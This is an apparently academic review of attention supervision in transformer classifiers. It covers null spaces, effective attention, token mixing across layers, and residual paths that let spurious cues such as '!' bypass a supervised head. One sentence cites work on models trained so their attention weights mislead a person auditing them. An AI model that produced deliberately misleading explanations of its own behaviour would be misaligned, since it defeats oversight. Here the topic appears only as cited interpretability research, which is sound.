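Two measurements support the claim that short texts have no null space in practice. Brunner and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia passages and found no null space in those with fewer than 64 tokens. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb and computed the rank of $T$ for reviews clipped to different lengths. The rank equaled the number of tokens up to 64 and stayed at 64 for longer reviews.

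So the theorem can't explain how a model trained on HateXplain or SST might keep relying on "!" after supervision. If supervision changes the attention weights on a short post while $T$ stays fixed, the head's output must also change, though the change may be small if the tokens involved have nearly equal value vectors.

### A limit set by the keys

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the proof overstates the problem even for long texts, because it leaves out how a head produces its weights. The weights come from the scores $QK^T/\sqrt{d}$, and the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the length $d_k$ of a key, also 64 in BERT. A complete attention matrix for 100 tokens might satisfy all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions but require scores of rank 99, which no choice of queries and keys could produce.

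To see how often this happens, they sampled IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. They then computed the scores each matrix would need, which the softmax determines up to a constant in each row. Every score matrix had full rank, which was above 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

This does not make the weights unique. The researchers drew the alternatives at random, and random matrices tend to have high rank, so the test is weak evidence about whether suitable low-rank alternatives exist. The paper proves that such alternatives exist for raw scores, before the softmax. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that shorter keys make the weights themselves more identifiable.

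The limit also barely restricts supervised attention in the last layer. It applies to all the rows of the attention matrix jointly, but only the [CLS] row matters in that layer, and a single row of scores has a rank of at most 1. On any one text, some query and set of keys can therefore produce any positive weights in the [CLS] row. Fixed keys would narrow the choice, but training adjusts the keys too.

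Their second proposal is to lengthen the value vectors to 512 dimensions, which matches both the size of the token vectors and the maximum number of tokens their model accepts, and to add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In principle, this makes the attention weights unique for every text the model can read. In their test on IMDb, however, the null space stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens. They suggest that longer texts contain more words with similar meanings, so some token vectors become linear combinations of others.

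With keys of length 64, the modified model was more accurate than the regular one on all ten classification tasks, for instance by 87.7% to 80.3% on IMDb and 59.2% to 57.4% on SST. Some of this improvement may come from the extra parameters. With keys of length 1, the two were about level on IMDb (88.8% and 88.4%), and the regular model did better on SST (64.3% to 59.9%). All of these were one-layer models trained from scratch. Getting the same guarantee in BERT would require changing its architecture and pretraining it again, and would add nothing for short posts, whose weights are already unique.

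### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues' own answer to the problem is to subtract the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. They split the weights into a component inside the null space of $T$ and a component at right angles to it, and call the second one effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A), \qquad A^{\perp}T = AT.$$

In the three-token example, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first token's effective attention is zero because its value is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output whatever its weight. The middle token has half the effective attention of the last one, even though it had 0.8 of the weight in the second case.

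This can change what a researcher concludes about a real model. In BERT, the separator token [SEP] attracts a large share of the weight in the middle layers, but Brunner and colleagues found that this peak disappears in effective attention, as does a peak on punctuation in the last few layers. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, checked this on BERT models fine-tuned for five tasks. For the [CLS] row in the last layer, they found that [SEP] lost its dominance on every task except sentiment classification, and that much of its weight appeared to shift to nouns, pronouns and verbs. [CLS] itself kept about the same weight, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had observed on a single head. On long texts, some of the attention that supervision removes from punctuation may therefore have had no effect, in which case removing it would lower the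 attention loss without changing what the model uses.

The entries of effective attention need not add up to 1, as the example shows, and they can be negative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that negative weights are difficult or impossible to interpret as a mixture of tokens. They subtract only the component in the null space of $[T, \mathbf{1}]$, which keeps the sum at 1, and call the result efficient attention. They offer a proof that its entries are never negative.

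The three-token example contradicts that proof. With values 0, 1 and 2 and weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the component along $(1, -2, 1)$ is about 0.142 times that vector. Subtracting it leaves roughly (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). These numbers add up to 1 and give the original output of 0.15, but one is negative. The proof uses induction on the number of tokens and reduces $n + 1$ weights to $n$ by solving for the last one. The remaining $n$ weights no longer add up to 1, so the induction hypothesis doesn't apply to them.

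Even with a corrected proof, efficient and effective attention can give different results. For the two original weightings, efficient attention is one third on each token, whereas effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4). Both definitions discard only what has no effect on the output, yet they differ on whether the first token matters as much as the others or not at all. Brunner and colleagues had considered a version based on $[T, \mathbf{1}]$ but thought it unclear how to interpret. Each definition uses a mathematical convention to choose from a family of weights that give the same output, so neither can show which tokens the model "really" used. For texts under 65 tokens, both normally equal the ordinary weights anyway.

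### What a model's whole function determines

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) proves that the input-output function of a stack of single-head attention layers almost always determines each layer's score matrix, which combines the query and key matrices. The theorem covers softmax attention. It does not contradict Brunner and colleagues' result, because it concerns which parameters can be determined from a network's outputs on every possible input, not on a single text.

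The theorem is about parameters, whereas Brunner and colleagues' is about the attention weights on one input. Both can hold, since many sets of weights may give the same output on one input even when only one score matrix fits the outputs on all inputs. The theorem has an encouraging consequence for attention supervision, although Konda does not draw it. The score matrices determine the attention weights on every input, so two networks covered by the theorem that have different attention weights must also produce different outputs on some input. Supervision therefore could not rearrange the weights and leave the function exactly as it was.

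This theorem does not establish the same result for BERT, because Konda's networks have no residual connections, feed-forward steps or parallel heads, all of which give a model other ways to compute the same thing. The theorem also treats two networks as different if their outputs differ even slightly on some input, including vectors that no real text would produce. These differences can be extremely small in deeper layers. In Konda's analysis of derivatives at the zero input, the last score matrix of a four-layer softmax network has no effect on any derivative below order 55. Even if supervision changes a model's function, the model may still rely on "!".

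### The same prediction from different weights

Jain and Wallace started the best-known dispute over attention by looking for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. This is a looser condition than requiring the same output from the attention step. Their main model was an LSTM with one layer of attention, the same general kind of network that Zhong and colleagues supervised. They trained it normally, froze everything except the attention weights, and tried other weights on each test text.

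"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports two tests of how much a model's prediction depends on its attention weights. The first shuffled the weights 100 times per text and measured how much the prediction changed. The second searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. In every data set, many texts had very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words seem to be enough to identify the positive cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

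Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, identify a simpler explanation that applies to SST, where sentences average 19 tokens and the null space of $T$ can't be the cause. A classifier with two labels reduces everything to a single score, which is a weighted average of one number per token. The three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 are an example of this. Keeping the score fixed and the weights' sum at 1 imposes two conditions, so the weights of a 19-token sentence can still vary in 17 directions. They can vary even more when the prediction is confident, because quite different scores then give almost the same probability. A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.98 and a score of 6 to more than 0.99.

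Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not, in general, explain a model's predictions. They also found that the weights agreed only modestly with other measures of word importance. They conceded that the trained attention component might never produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They still described supervising attention with human rationales as potentially promising.

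Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was the first of those concessions. The attention component had been trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace detached it and chose new weights separately for each text. This does not show that any single model would produce such weights across a data set. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With equal weights on all tokens, the F1 score on the positive class fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST.

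They then trained the kind of model that Jain and Wallace had not. Its loss rewarded predictions close to those of an ordinary model and attention weights far from that model's, with a factor $\lambda$ to balance the two:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b).$$

TVD is the difference between the two models' predictions, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. To check whether the new weights meant anything, they were used to guide a simpler network. This network processes each word separately and averages the results using the weights it is given. The table shows F1 scores for $\lambda = 0.001$. Distance is the average difference between the two models' attention weights, with a maximum possible value of about 0.69.

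| Data set | Ordinary model | Retrained model | Distance | Simple network, ordinary weights | Simple network, retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the retrained model's attention was almost as different from the original's as possible, with no loss in F1. But the simple network scored only 0.700 with the retrained model's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in attention weights should be cautious, because a single trained model can reach the same predictions with other weights. They also concluded that ordinary training still puts something meaningful into the weights, since a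 network that never sees a word's context can use them. These results don't count against attention weights as plausible explanations, because plausible explanations don't have to be unique.

Naim and Asher later reported that the original and retrained weights have nearly the same efficient attention, which would mean the difference between the weights was mostly noise. Their figures are less clear, because the two efficient versions were 0.33 apart on IMDb and 0.70 apart on 20 Newsgroups, while the predictions were 0.03 and 0.17 apart on the same measure. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) also trained models whose attention weights could mislead a person auditing the models.

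Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained model is the closest of these cases to attention supervision. In both, an extra loss moves the attention weights while another term keeps the predictions good. If training can move attention this far with so little effect on the predictions, it might also move it onto the rationale with little effect. However, the retrained model could put its weight anywhere far from the original, whereas a supervised model has to put it on specific words. The convex-hull condition shows how much harder that can be.

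These comparisons also don't test which cues a model relies on, because that would require changing the text. Jain and Wallace varied the attention weights but kept the text fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared predictions on ordinary test texts, where cues such as "great" and "!" tend to point to the same label.

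## A token's vector carries information from other tokens

On a short text, moving a head's attention weights onto the rationale normally changes what the head passes on. In a late layer, though, the head can still pass on information about "!" after the move, because the vector at the position of "great" may already contain it.

### The running example in two layers

Keep "great" at (1, 0) and "!" at (0, 1), let value vectors equal the current token vectors, and leave out the feed-forward and rescaling steps. [CLS] starts empty, at (0, 0), and stays that way until layer 2. In layer 1, a head at the position of "great" gives half its weight to "!" and half to [CLS], which adds nothing. With the residual connection, the new vector at that position is

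$$(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 1) = (1,\ 0.5).$$

In layer 2, [CLS] gives a weight of 1 to the position of "great", as the target requires, and receives (1, 0.5). If the classifier's weights are (0, 2), the score for "positive" is $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The table shows the score for other versions of the review, with "dull" represented by the vector (−1, 0).

| Review | Vector at the marked word after layer 1 | Attention weight on the marked word | Score for "positive" |
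|---|---|---|---|
| great ! | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| great | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| dull ! | (−1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| dull | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The attention loss is zero for all four reviews, so the weak claim holds, but the strong claim fails because the score depends only on the "!". The null space does not cause this failure, because no other weights would give the output (1, 0.5). All the information in [CLS] also came through the supervised head, so the failure does not depend on evidence stored in [CLS] by an earlier layer.

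Training could plausibly lead to such a model. If $o$ is the supervised head's output and $v_j$ the value vector at position $j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial v_j} = a_j\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial o}.$$

Raising the weight on "great" from 0.3 to 1 therefore more than triples the share of the classification gradient that reaches the vector at that position. If "!" helps predict the label in the training data, part of this gradient pushes the model to move information about punctuation into that vector. The gradient may fade once "great" alone gives the right label, but fine-tuning only has to teach the model this mixing if pretraining has not already done so.

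### How much of a word remains in its own vector

Brunner and colleagues measured information mixing in pretrained BERT with a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ before the first layer and $e_j^l$ for the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$. The gradient of $e_j^l$ with respect to $x_i$ describes how the later vector would respond to a small change in the input token. The method reduces each gradient to its size and divides by the total over all $d_s$ tokens:

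$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{d_s} \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

The result is a share between 0 and 1. In the running example, with the attention weights held fixed, the vector at "great" responds half as strongly to "!" as to "great", so the share is two thirds for "great" and one third for "!".

On 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase data set, the median token contributed 30.6% of its own vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, every token was the largest single contributor to its own vector. By the sixth layer, 18% of tokens were no longer the largest contributor, and in the last two layers 30% were not. Results were similar on two other data sets, with slightly higher shares where the texts were shorter.

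The pairs averaged 58 tokens, so if all tokens contributed equally to a vector, each would contribute 1.7%. A token that contributes 10.7% to its own vector still contributes about six times that. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs also contributed more to their own vectors than prepositions, pronouns and determiners did, so words such as "great" and "hate" are probably less diluted than the typical token.

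Even so, the usual supervised heads work with heavily mixed vectors. A head in BERT's last layer uses the eleventh layer's output vectors, and the head that Eilertsen and colleagues supervise uses the eighth layer's. At both layers the median share is between 10.7% and 14.4%, so supervising a few layers below the top avoids little of the mixing.

### Recovering the word from its vector

The same study contains the best evidence for the opposing view. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a token's late vector back into its input vector, then looked up the most similar input vector in the same text. For last-layer vectors, this identified the right token 93% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for random guessing. Supporters of attention supervision could reasonably argue that each position still represents its original word, and that attention weights on positions can therefore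 be read as weights on words.

In the running example, the vector (1, 0.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "great" and 0.45 with "!". A lookup returns "great" without any trained map, even though the classifier uses only the entry that came from "!". Recovering a word's identity from its vector therefore does not rule out that the vector also carries information from other tokens, and a vector with 768 entries has room for both.

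Brunner and colleagues found direct signs that a token's vector carries information from other tokens. In addition to maps that recovered a token from its own vector, they trained maps to recover the tokens one, two or three places away from that same vector. These worked much less well, and worse with distance and depth, but they did recover some neighbors. The researchers thought it unclear whether recovering a token was enough to equate a vector from a late layer with its input word, so they also measured how much information from other tokens was mixed into each vector.

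It is also unclear how the last layer comes to contain the word's identity. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review, describes work by Voita and colleagues on models trained, like BERT, to fill in missing words. In those models, the early layers took in context and lost some of the token's identity, and the final layers reconstructed it. This does not fit easily with Brunner and colleagues' finding that tokens become harder to recover with depth. If it is right, part of the 93% may reflect how well the model can infer a word from its context, which depends on mixing information across tokens.

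Because "great" can be recovered from the vector, a classifier could use that word and ignore the rest of the vector. The strong claim could therefore hold under last-layer supervision, but the attention loss does not favor classifiers that ignore the other information.

### Does local mixing protect phrases?

Brunner and colleagues also found that most mixing is local. At every depth they examined, a token's nearest neighbors contributed the most to its vector, although the contribution of distant tokens grew in the later layers.

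This suggests that supervising whole phrases is safer than supervising single words. If an annotator marks "not good at all", much of the information that the vector at "good" takes from other words comes from marked ones, so a prediction based on that vector would still rest largely on the rationale. If the annotator marks only "good", the information from other words all comes from unmarked ones. However, longer rationales can include filler words, like those in Zhong and colleagues' news data.

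The protection is also weakest at the edge of a phrase, where punctuation tends to be. In "great!", the exclamation mark is the spurious cue, and it sits right next to the rationale word. Some tasks have few phrases to mark. In Stacey and colleagues' example of the dog that swims and sleeps, the rationale consists of single words scattered over two sentences.

Besides, the mixing is local only on average. In one of Brunner and colleagues' sentence pairs, the vector for "fit" got most of its outside information from neighboring words in the early layers. In the last layers, that information came from "strategy", several words away, and from the matching "fit" in the other sentence. A classifier may need very little distant information. For example, whether a review ends in "!" is a single yes-or-no fact. Phrase supervision should reduce the average amount of information from outside the phrase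 at the attended positions, but it cannot ensure that a particular cue is absent.

### Measures that disagree about the amount

The size of a gradient is only a proxy for how much a token contributes. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector. A large vector can contribute a lot even when small changes in it have little effect on the output.

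They instead split the output of each layer's attention step, including the residual connection and the rescaling, into one vector from the token's own position and one from all the other positions, and compare their lengths. On average, the other positions accounted for only 18.8% of the summed lengths in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar model. Based on attention weights alone, the shares would have been 97.1% and 95.8%. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection, which carries a much longer vector than the heads produce.

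This is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' findings because 18.8% is the amount mixed in at one layer, and each layer starts from vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. As a rough approximation, suppose that every layer keeps 81.2% of what was at a position and that nothing that leaves a position returns to it.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median own share, Brunner and colleagues | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
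| $0.812^l$, from Kobayashi and colleagues' average | 81% | 29% | 8% |

The two methods give very different results for the first layer but similar results after the last. The calculation treats vector lengths as if they were shares and leaves out the feed-forward steps, so the agreement at the end may be partly coincidence. Part of the first-layer difference arises because Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of dozens of separate gradients, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the other positions' contributions together before measuring their size, which lets opposing contributions cancel.

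Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, also point out that the residual connection preserves a vector that has already accumulated context. Their measure, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and records how much the layer's output vectors change direction. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, it includes the feed-forward step.

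They tested it on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does" for the masked word and only "pictures" determines the answer. The masked position starts out with the same token in every sentence, so its vector can support the right answer only if it has taken in information from other tokens. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time. Information from other tokens can therefore determine a prediction, at least where pretraining has trained the model to depend on it. Masked positions are a more extreme case than ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that they take in more context than other positions in the middle and later layers.

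Value Zeroing picked out words such as "pictures" better than the other measures, while attention weights did worse than random scores. Mohebbi and colleagues also found that gradient-based scores rated these words most important in the early layers, although the masked vector held more usable information about them in the later layers. Those scores were gradients of the prediction, whereas Brunner and colleagues used gradients between vectors, but the result is still a reason for caution about layer-by-layer gradient figures. Value Zeroing's scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of blanking out each word in the fine-tuned model, though this was the highest of the methods compared.

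### Larger and newer models

More recent studies mostly examine decoders, which are models that generate text and in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Information from a cue can therefore spread only to later positions. In "great!", the vector at "!" can contain information from "great", but not the reverse.

The newest measurement comes from *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared the vectors of words that serve as both noun and verb, such as "walk", across many sentences in six decoders with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the last layer, the word's identity accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between vectors, and 56% to 72% was specific to the context. The word's share fell with model size in both model families, from 36% to 26% in one and from 22% to 19% in the other in the comparison of nouns with verbs.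 These figures may overstate the mixing in a classifier like BERT, because these words depend on context more than most and a decoder's last layer has to predict the next word.

Two other studies are consistent with this. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that in larger models, more of each vector encodes neighboring words and less encodes the token itself, although the largest vectors in the study have only 768 entries. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that in a Llama model with a billion parameters, vectors in deeper layers carry more information and keep gaining information over a longer run of preceding tokens.

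Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions contributed less per layer in the largest BERT (15%) than in the smallest (37%), but the largest has 24 layers and the smallest has two. Compounded as before, these figures would leave a token with about 2% of its own vector in the largest model and 40% in the smallest.

Very large models can slow this mixing. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same gradient as Brunner and colleagues, but without dividing by the total. They argue that heads limit mixing by putting most of their weight on a special first token whose value vector is small, so they add little to any token's vector. In Llama 3.1 405B, this token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt. To test the idea in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured the effect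 on the vectors at other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the first token, but it still spread with the token in place, so large models reduce mixing but don't prevent it.

In all of these studies, vectors in late layers contain a good deal of information besides their own word, but the results differ on how much enters at each layer. None of the measurements comes from a model with supervised attention, which might mix information between tokens more or less than an ordinary model does.

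### Which part of the mixture the classifier uses

The average amount of mixing doesn't show whether a prediction depends on that mixing. In the running example, the vector is (1, 0.5) and Hidden Token Attribution gives "!" a share of one third, whether the classifier's weights are (0, 2) or (2, 0). But the score depends only on "!" with the first set of weights and only on "great" with the second.

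*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes a method called ALTI that partly addresses this problem. For each layer, ALTI scores how close each position's contribution is to the layer's output vector, then multiplies these scores across layers to trace credit back to the input tokens. In the running example, ALTI gives "great" two thirds of the credit and "!" one third, whereas the attention weights in layer 2 give "!" none.

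Tracking the mixture this way identified influential words better than the alternatives in deletion tests. On film-review sentences, deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered an ordinary BERT classifier's confidence by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.22 for the best gradient method and 0.07 for attention rollout. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices themselves and assumes that heads and residual connections matter equally. But Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI leaves out the classifier on top, so it too would produce the same result for (0, 2) and (2, 0).

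Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, address this directly. They write each vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token,

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k},$$

and carry the parts separately through every layer and then through the classifier. In the example, (1, 0.5) splits into (1, 0) from "great" and (0, 0.5) from "!". The classifier (0, 2) turns these into scores of 0 and 1, and the classifier (2, 0) into 2 and 0. Keeping the parts as vectors is what makes this possible. ALTI and attention rollout reduce each contribution to a single number at every layer, which discards the direction that the classifier responds to.

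The parts add up exactly to the model's real score, but Modarressi and colleagues had to choose how to divide it. The feed-forward step is not linear, so they replace its activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the right total for that text. They also split up the model's constant terms using their own rule. Other reasonable rules would give somewhat different parts.

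DecompX is suited to the concern Ferreira and colleagues raise about supervised classifiers, that top-layer supervision can leave implausible computations hidden in lower layers. However, DecompX takes the attention weights as given. If a "!" affects the prediction only by changing how much weight a head gives to "great", it credits the effect to "great". Deleting the "!" and running the model again would reveal the effect of the "!".

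## Paths that avoid the supervised attention weights

In the previous example, information about the "!" passed through the supervised head as part of the vector at "great". It can also bypass that head if an earlier layer brings it to [CLS], where the residual connection preserves it. The supervised head then adds information from "great" to a vector that already contains information about the "!".

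### The update at [CLS]

Leave out the rescaling steps and write $x$ for the vector at [CLS] when it enters a layer. The layer turns it into

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_h + \text{FFN}\Big(x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_h\Big), \qquad o_h = \sum_j a^h_j\, t^h_j.$$

Here $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, $a^h_j$ is its attention weight on token $j$, and $t^h_j$ is that token's value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. If the attention loss covers one head, it depends only on that head's weights $a^h_j$. As long as those weights stay the same, the old vector $x$, the other eleven heads, the vectors $t^h_j$ and the feed-forward output can all change without affecting the loss.

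In the running example, suppose that [CLS] gives half its layer-1 weight to "!" and half to itself. It starts at (0, 0), so it becomes (0, 0.5). The vector at "great" stays at (1, 0), with no mixing. In layer 2, the supervised head gives "great" a weight of 1, and the result is

$$(0,\ 0.5) + (1,\ 0) = (1,\ 0.5).$$

With the classifier weights (0, 2), all four versions of the review get the same scores as in the mixing example, 1 with the "!" and 0 without it. The attention loss is again zero, but this time the supervised head passes on only the marked word.

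Supervision does little to discourage this during training. Because $x'$ contains $x$ unchanged, the classification gradient reaches $x$ by a direct route that does not depend on the supervised weights. The heads that brought "!" to [CLS] in layer 1 therefore keep receiving this gradient even after all the layer-2 weight has moved to "great". The attention loss also sends a gradient to $x$ through the head's query, but that gradient does not train the model to remove information about punctuation from $x$.

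### How much of the attention the loss covers

For a 50-token text, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 12 × 12 × 50 = 7,200 attention distributions, one for each position in each head. The table shows how many of them an attention loss covers in different set-ups.

| Supervised weights | Distributions covered, out of 7,200 |
|---|---|
| [CLS] in one head of one layer, as in Eilertsen and colleagues | 1 |
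| [CLS] in three heads of the last layer, as in Stacey and colleagues | 3 |
| [CLS] in every head of the last layer | 12 |
| [CLS] in the last layer, averaged over heads, as in Ferreira and colleagues | the mean of 12 |
| [CLS] in every head of every layer | 144 |

The total of 7,200 somewhat overstates the model's freedom, since it includes 588 last-layer distributions for positions other than [CLS], and these cannot affect the label. Counting only the 144 distributions for [CLS] is fairer, but a last-layer loss covers only 12 of them. The other 132 belong to heads in the eleven lower layers, which add to the [CLS] representation before the supervised heads operate.

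Eilertsen and colleagues supervise one of the model's 144 attention heads. Of the others, 96 are in lower layers, 11 are in the same layer and 36 are in higher layers. The attention loss applies only to posts that annotators labeled offensive or hateful and that have rationales, so it doesn't constrain any of the 144 attention distributions on a post labeled normal.

Supervising the mean attention weights over heads can be an even weaker constraint. Suppose the target puts all its weight on "great", and eleven heads match it while a twelfth gives all its weight to "!". The mean weights are 0.917 and 0.083, so a squared-error loss on the mean is $2 \times (1/12)^2 = 0.014$. Averaging the heads' separate losses gives $2/12 = 0.167$, twelve times as much. With absolute error, which Ferreira and colleagues use, the two methods give the same loss in this example. With either type of error, a mean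 close to the target does not guarantee that every head is close to it.

### The vector already at [CLS]

In a 2021 study of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that other positions contribute an average of 18.8% to a token's representation at each layer. This indicates that a layer's heads do not largely replace the representation they receive, so the residual path matters more than it would if they did.

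That share is 85.2% within the heads' output alone. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and the rescaling step accounts for the rest of the drop. The heads' output is short partly because the value and output matrices shrink the vectors to about 0.88 of their length on average across BERT's layers. Heads also tend to put large weights on vectors that are already short.

The share from other positions tends to fall with depth and is roughly 15% to 20% in the middle and later layers, where researchers usually apply supervision. If twelve heads contributed equally and in the same direction, a single supervised head would supply less than 2% of the vector.

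These figures are averages over tokens in models without attention supervision. Individual values range from 1.3% to 61.3%, so some attention steps change a vector a great deal, and fine-tuning may increase how much information attention adds to [CLS]. Even a small attention output can determine the label if the classifier gives it a large weight. The measurements show that the residual connection preserves a lot of earlier information, but not whether a classifier uses that information more than the supervised head's output.

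### Small weights on long vectors

Even inside the supervised head, the loss controls only one of the factors that determine how much a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector,

$$\lVert a_j t_j \rVert = a_j \lVert t_j \rVert,$$

instead of the weight alone. A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a long enough vector can make up for a small weight. If "great" has a weight of 0.99 and the vector (1, 0), and "!" has a weight of 0.01 and the vector (0, 50), the output is (0.99, 0.5). The squared-error attention loss is only 0.0002, but the classifier (0, 2) still gives the review a score of 1.

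A 50-fold difference in vector length would be unusual. In pretrained BERT, vector lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around their average. In the head where they varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times the length of the shortest (12.66 against 0.96). Even then, a weight of 0.01 on "!" would leave its contribution only about an eighth as long as that of "great". When attention matches the rationale almost perfectly, differences in vector length are therefore unlikely to let the model rely on "!", unless fine-tuning lengthens its vector considerably. However, many supervised models match the rationale far less closely, and a much smaller difference in length would offset a weight of 0.1 on "!".

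Pretrained BERT mostly does the reverse, using short vectors to cancel large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length for the separator token [SEP], compared with −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head that puts most of its weight on [SEP] therefore adds very little to the vector it updates, which supports an earlier proposal that heads attend to [SEP] when their output would not be useful.

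Attention supervision could lead a head to treat the rationale in the same way. The head would give "great" a weight near 1 but a very short value vector, so it would contribute almost nothing, and other heads would supply the evidence for the label. The attention loss would not penalize this because it does not train the supervised head's value matrix. The classification loss would penalize it only if the model needed that head's output.

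Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's contribution to an output $o$ as

$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert t_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, t_j).$$

The cosine is positive if the token's vector points the same way as the output and negative if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1, although some may be negative. In the example with the long vector, "!" has an attention weight of 0.01 but a contribution of 0.20. Its effect on the label is even larger, because the classifier (0, 2) gives no weight to anything that "great" adds to the output.

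Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four text-generating models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens in each head, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the models predicted the text. With a good ranking, prediction should get much worse. Rankings by raw attention weight did worst, and multiplying the weights by vector length improved them. Dividing by the length of the layer's attention output added little, while including direction gave the largest improvement. The methods came out in the same order when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed instead, a test in which a good ranking should do little damage.

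They also calculated how much of the variation in contributions each factor accounts for in Llama 3.1 8B. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone account for 45%, weights times length for 58%, and weights times direction for 83%. The measure is defined as the product of the three factors, so these percentages only describe its makeup, and the independent support for it comes from the removal tests. The gap between attention and contribution is most extreme for the first token, which receives 71% of the attention but makes 14% of the contribution.

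These results count against reading raw weights as amounts of evidence, but weight is still a factor in every contribution, and moving it onto the rationale will usually change the contributions too. The measure covers only the output of the attention step and leaves out the old vector $x$, so it would not detect a "!" that [CLS] had picked up in an earlier layer. All four models are decoders without attention supervision, although the formula applies equally to BERT.

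### What the feed-forward step can do

The feed-forward step cannot move information between positions, but it can change how much each part of a mixed vector matters. Suppose the heads leave (1, 0.05) at [CLS], so very little of the "!" gets through. If one hidden unit copies the second entry and has output weights (0, 9), the feed-forward step adds (0, 0.45) through the residual connection, which restores the vector to (1, 0.5). This amplification raises the classifier's score from 0.1 to 1, so attention needs to deliver only a tenth of the cue.

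*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much real feed-forward steps change the mixture. For each layer, the study ranked tokens by their estimated contribution to each vector before and after the step, then compared the rankings. A score of 0 means that the ranking stayed the same. The average was 0.21 for BERT and 0.15 for GPT-2, a small decoder. Rescaling changed the rankings more, with scores of 0.27 for BERT and 0.38 for GPT-2.

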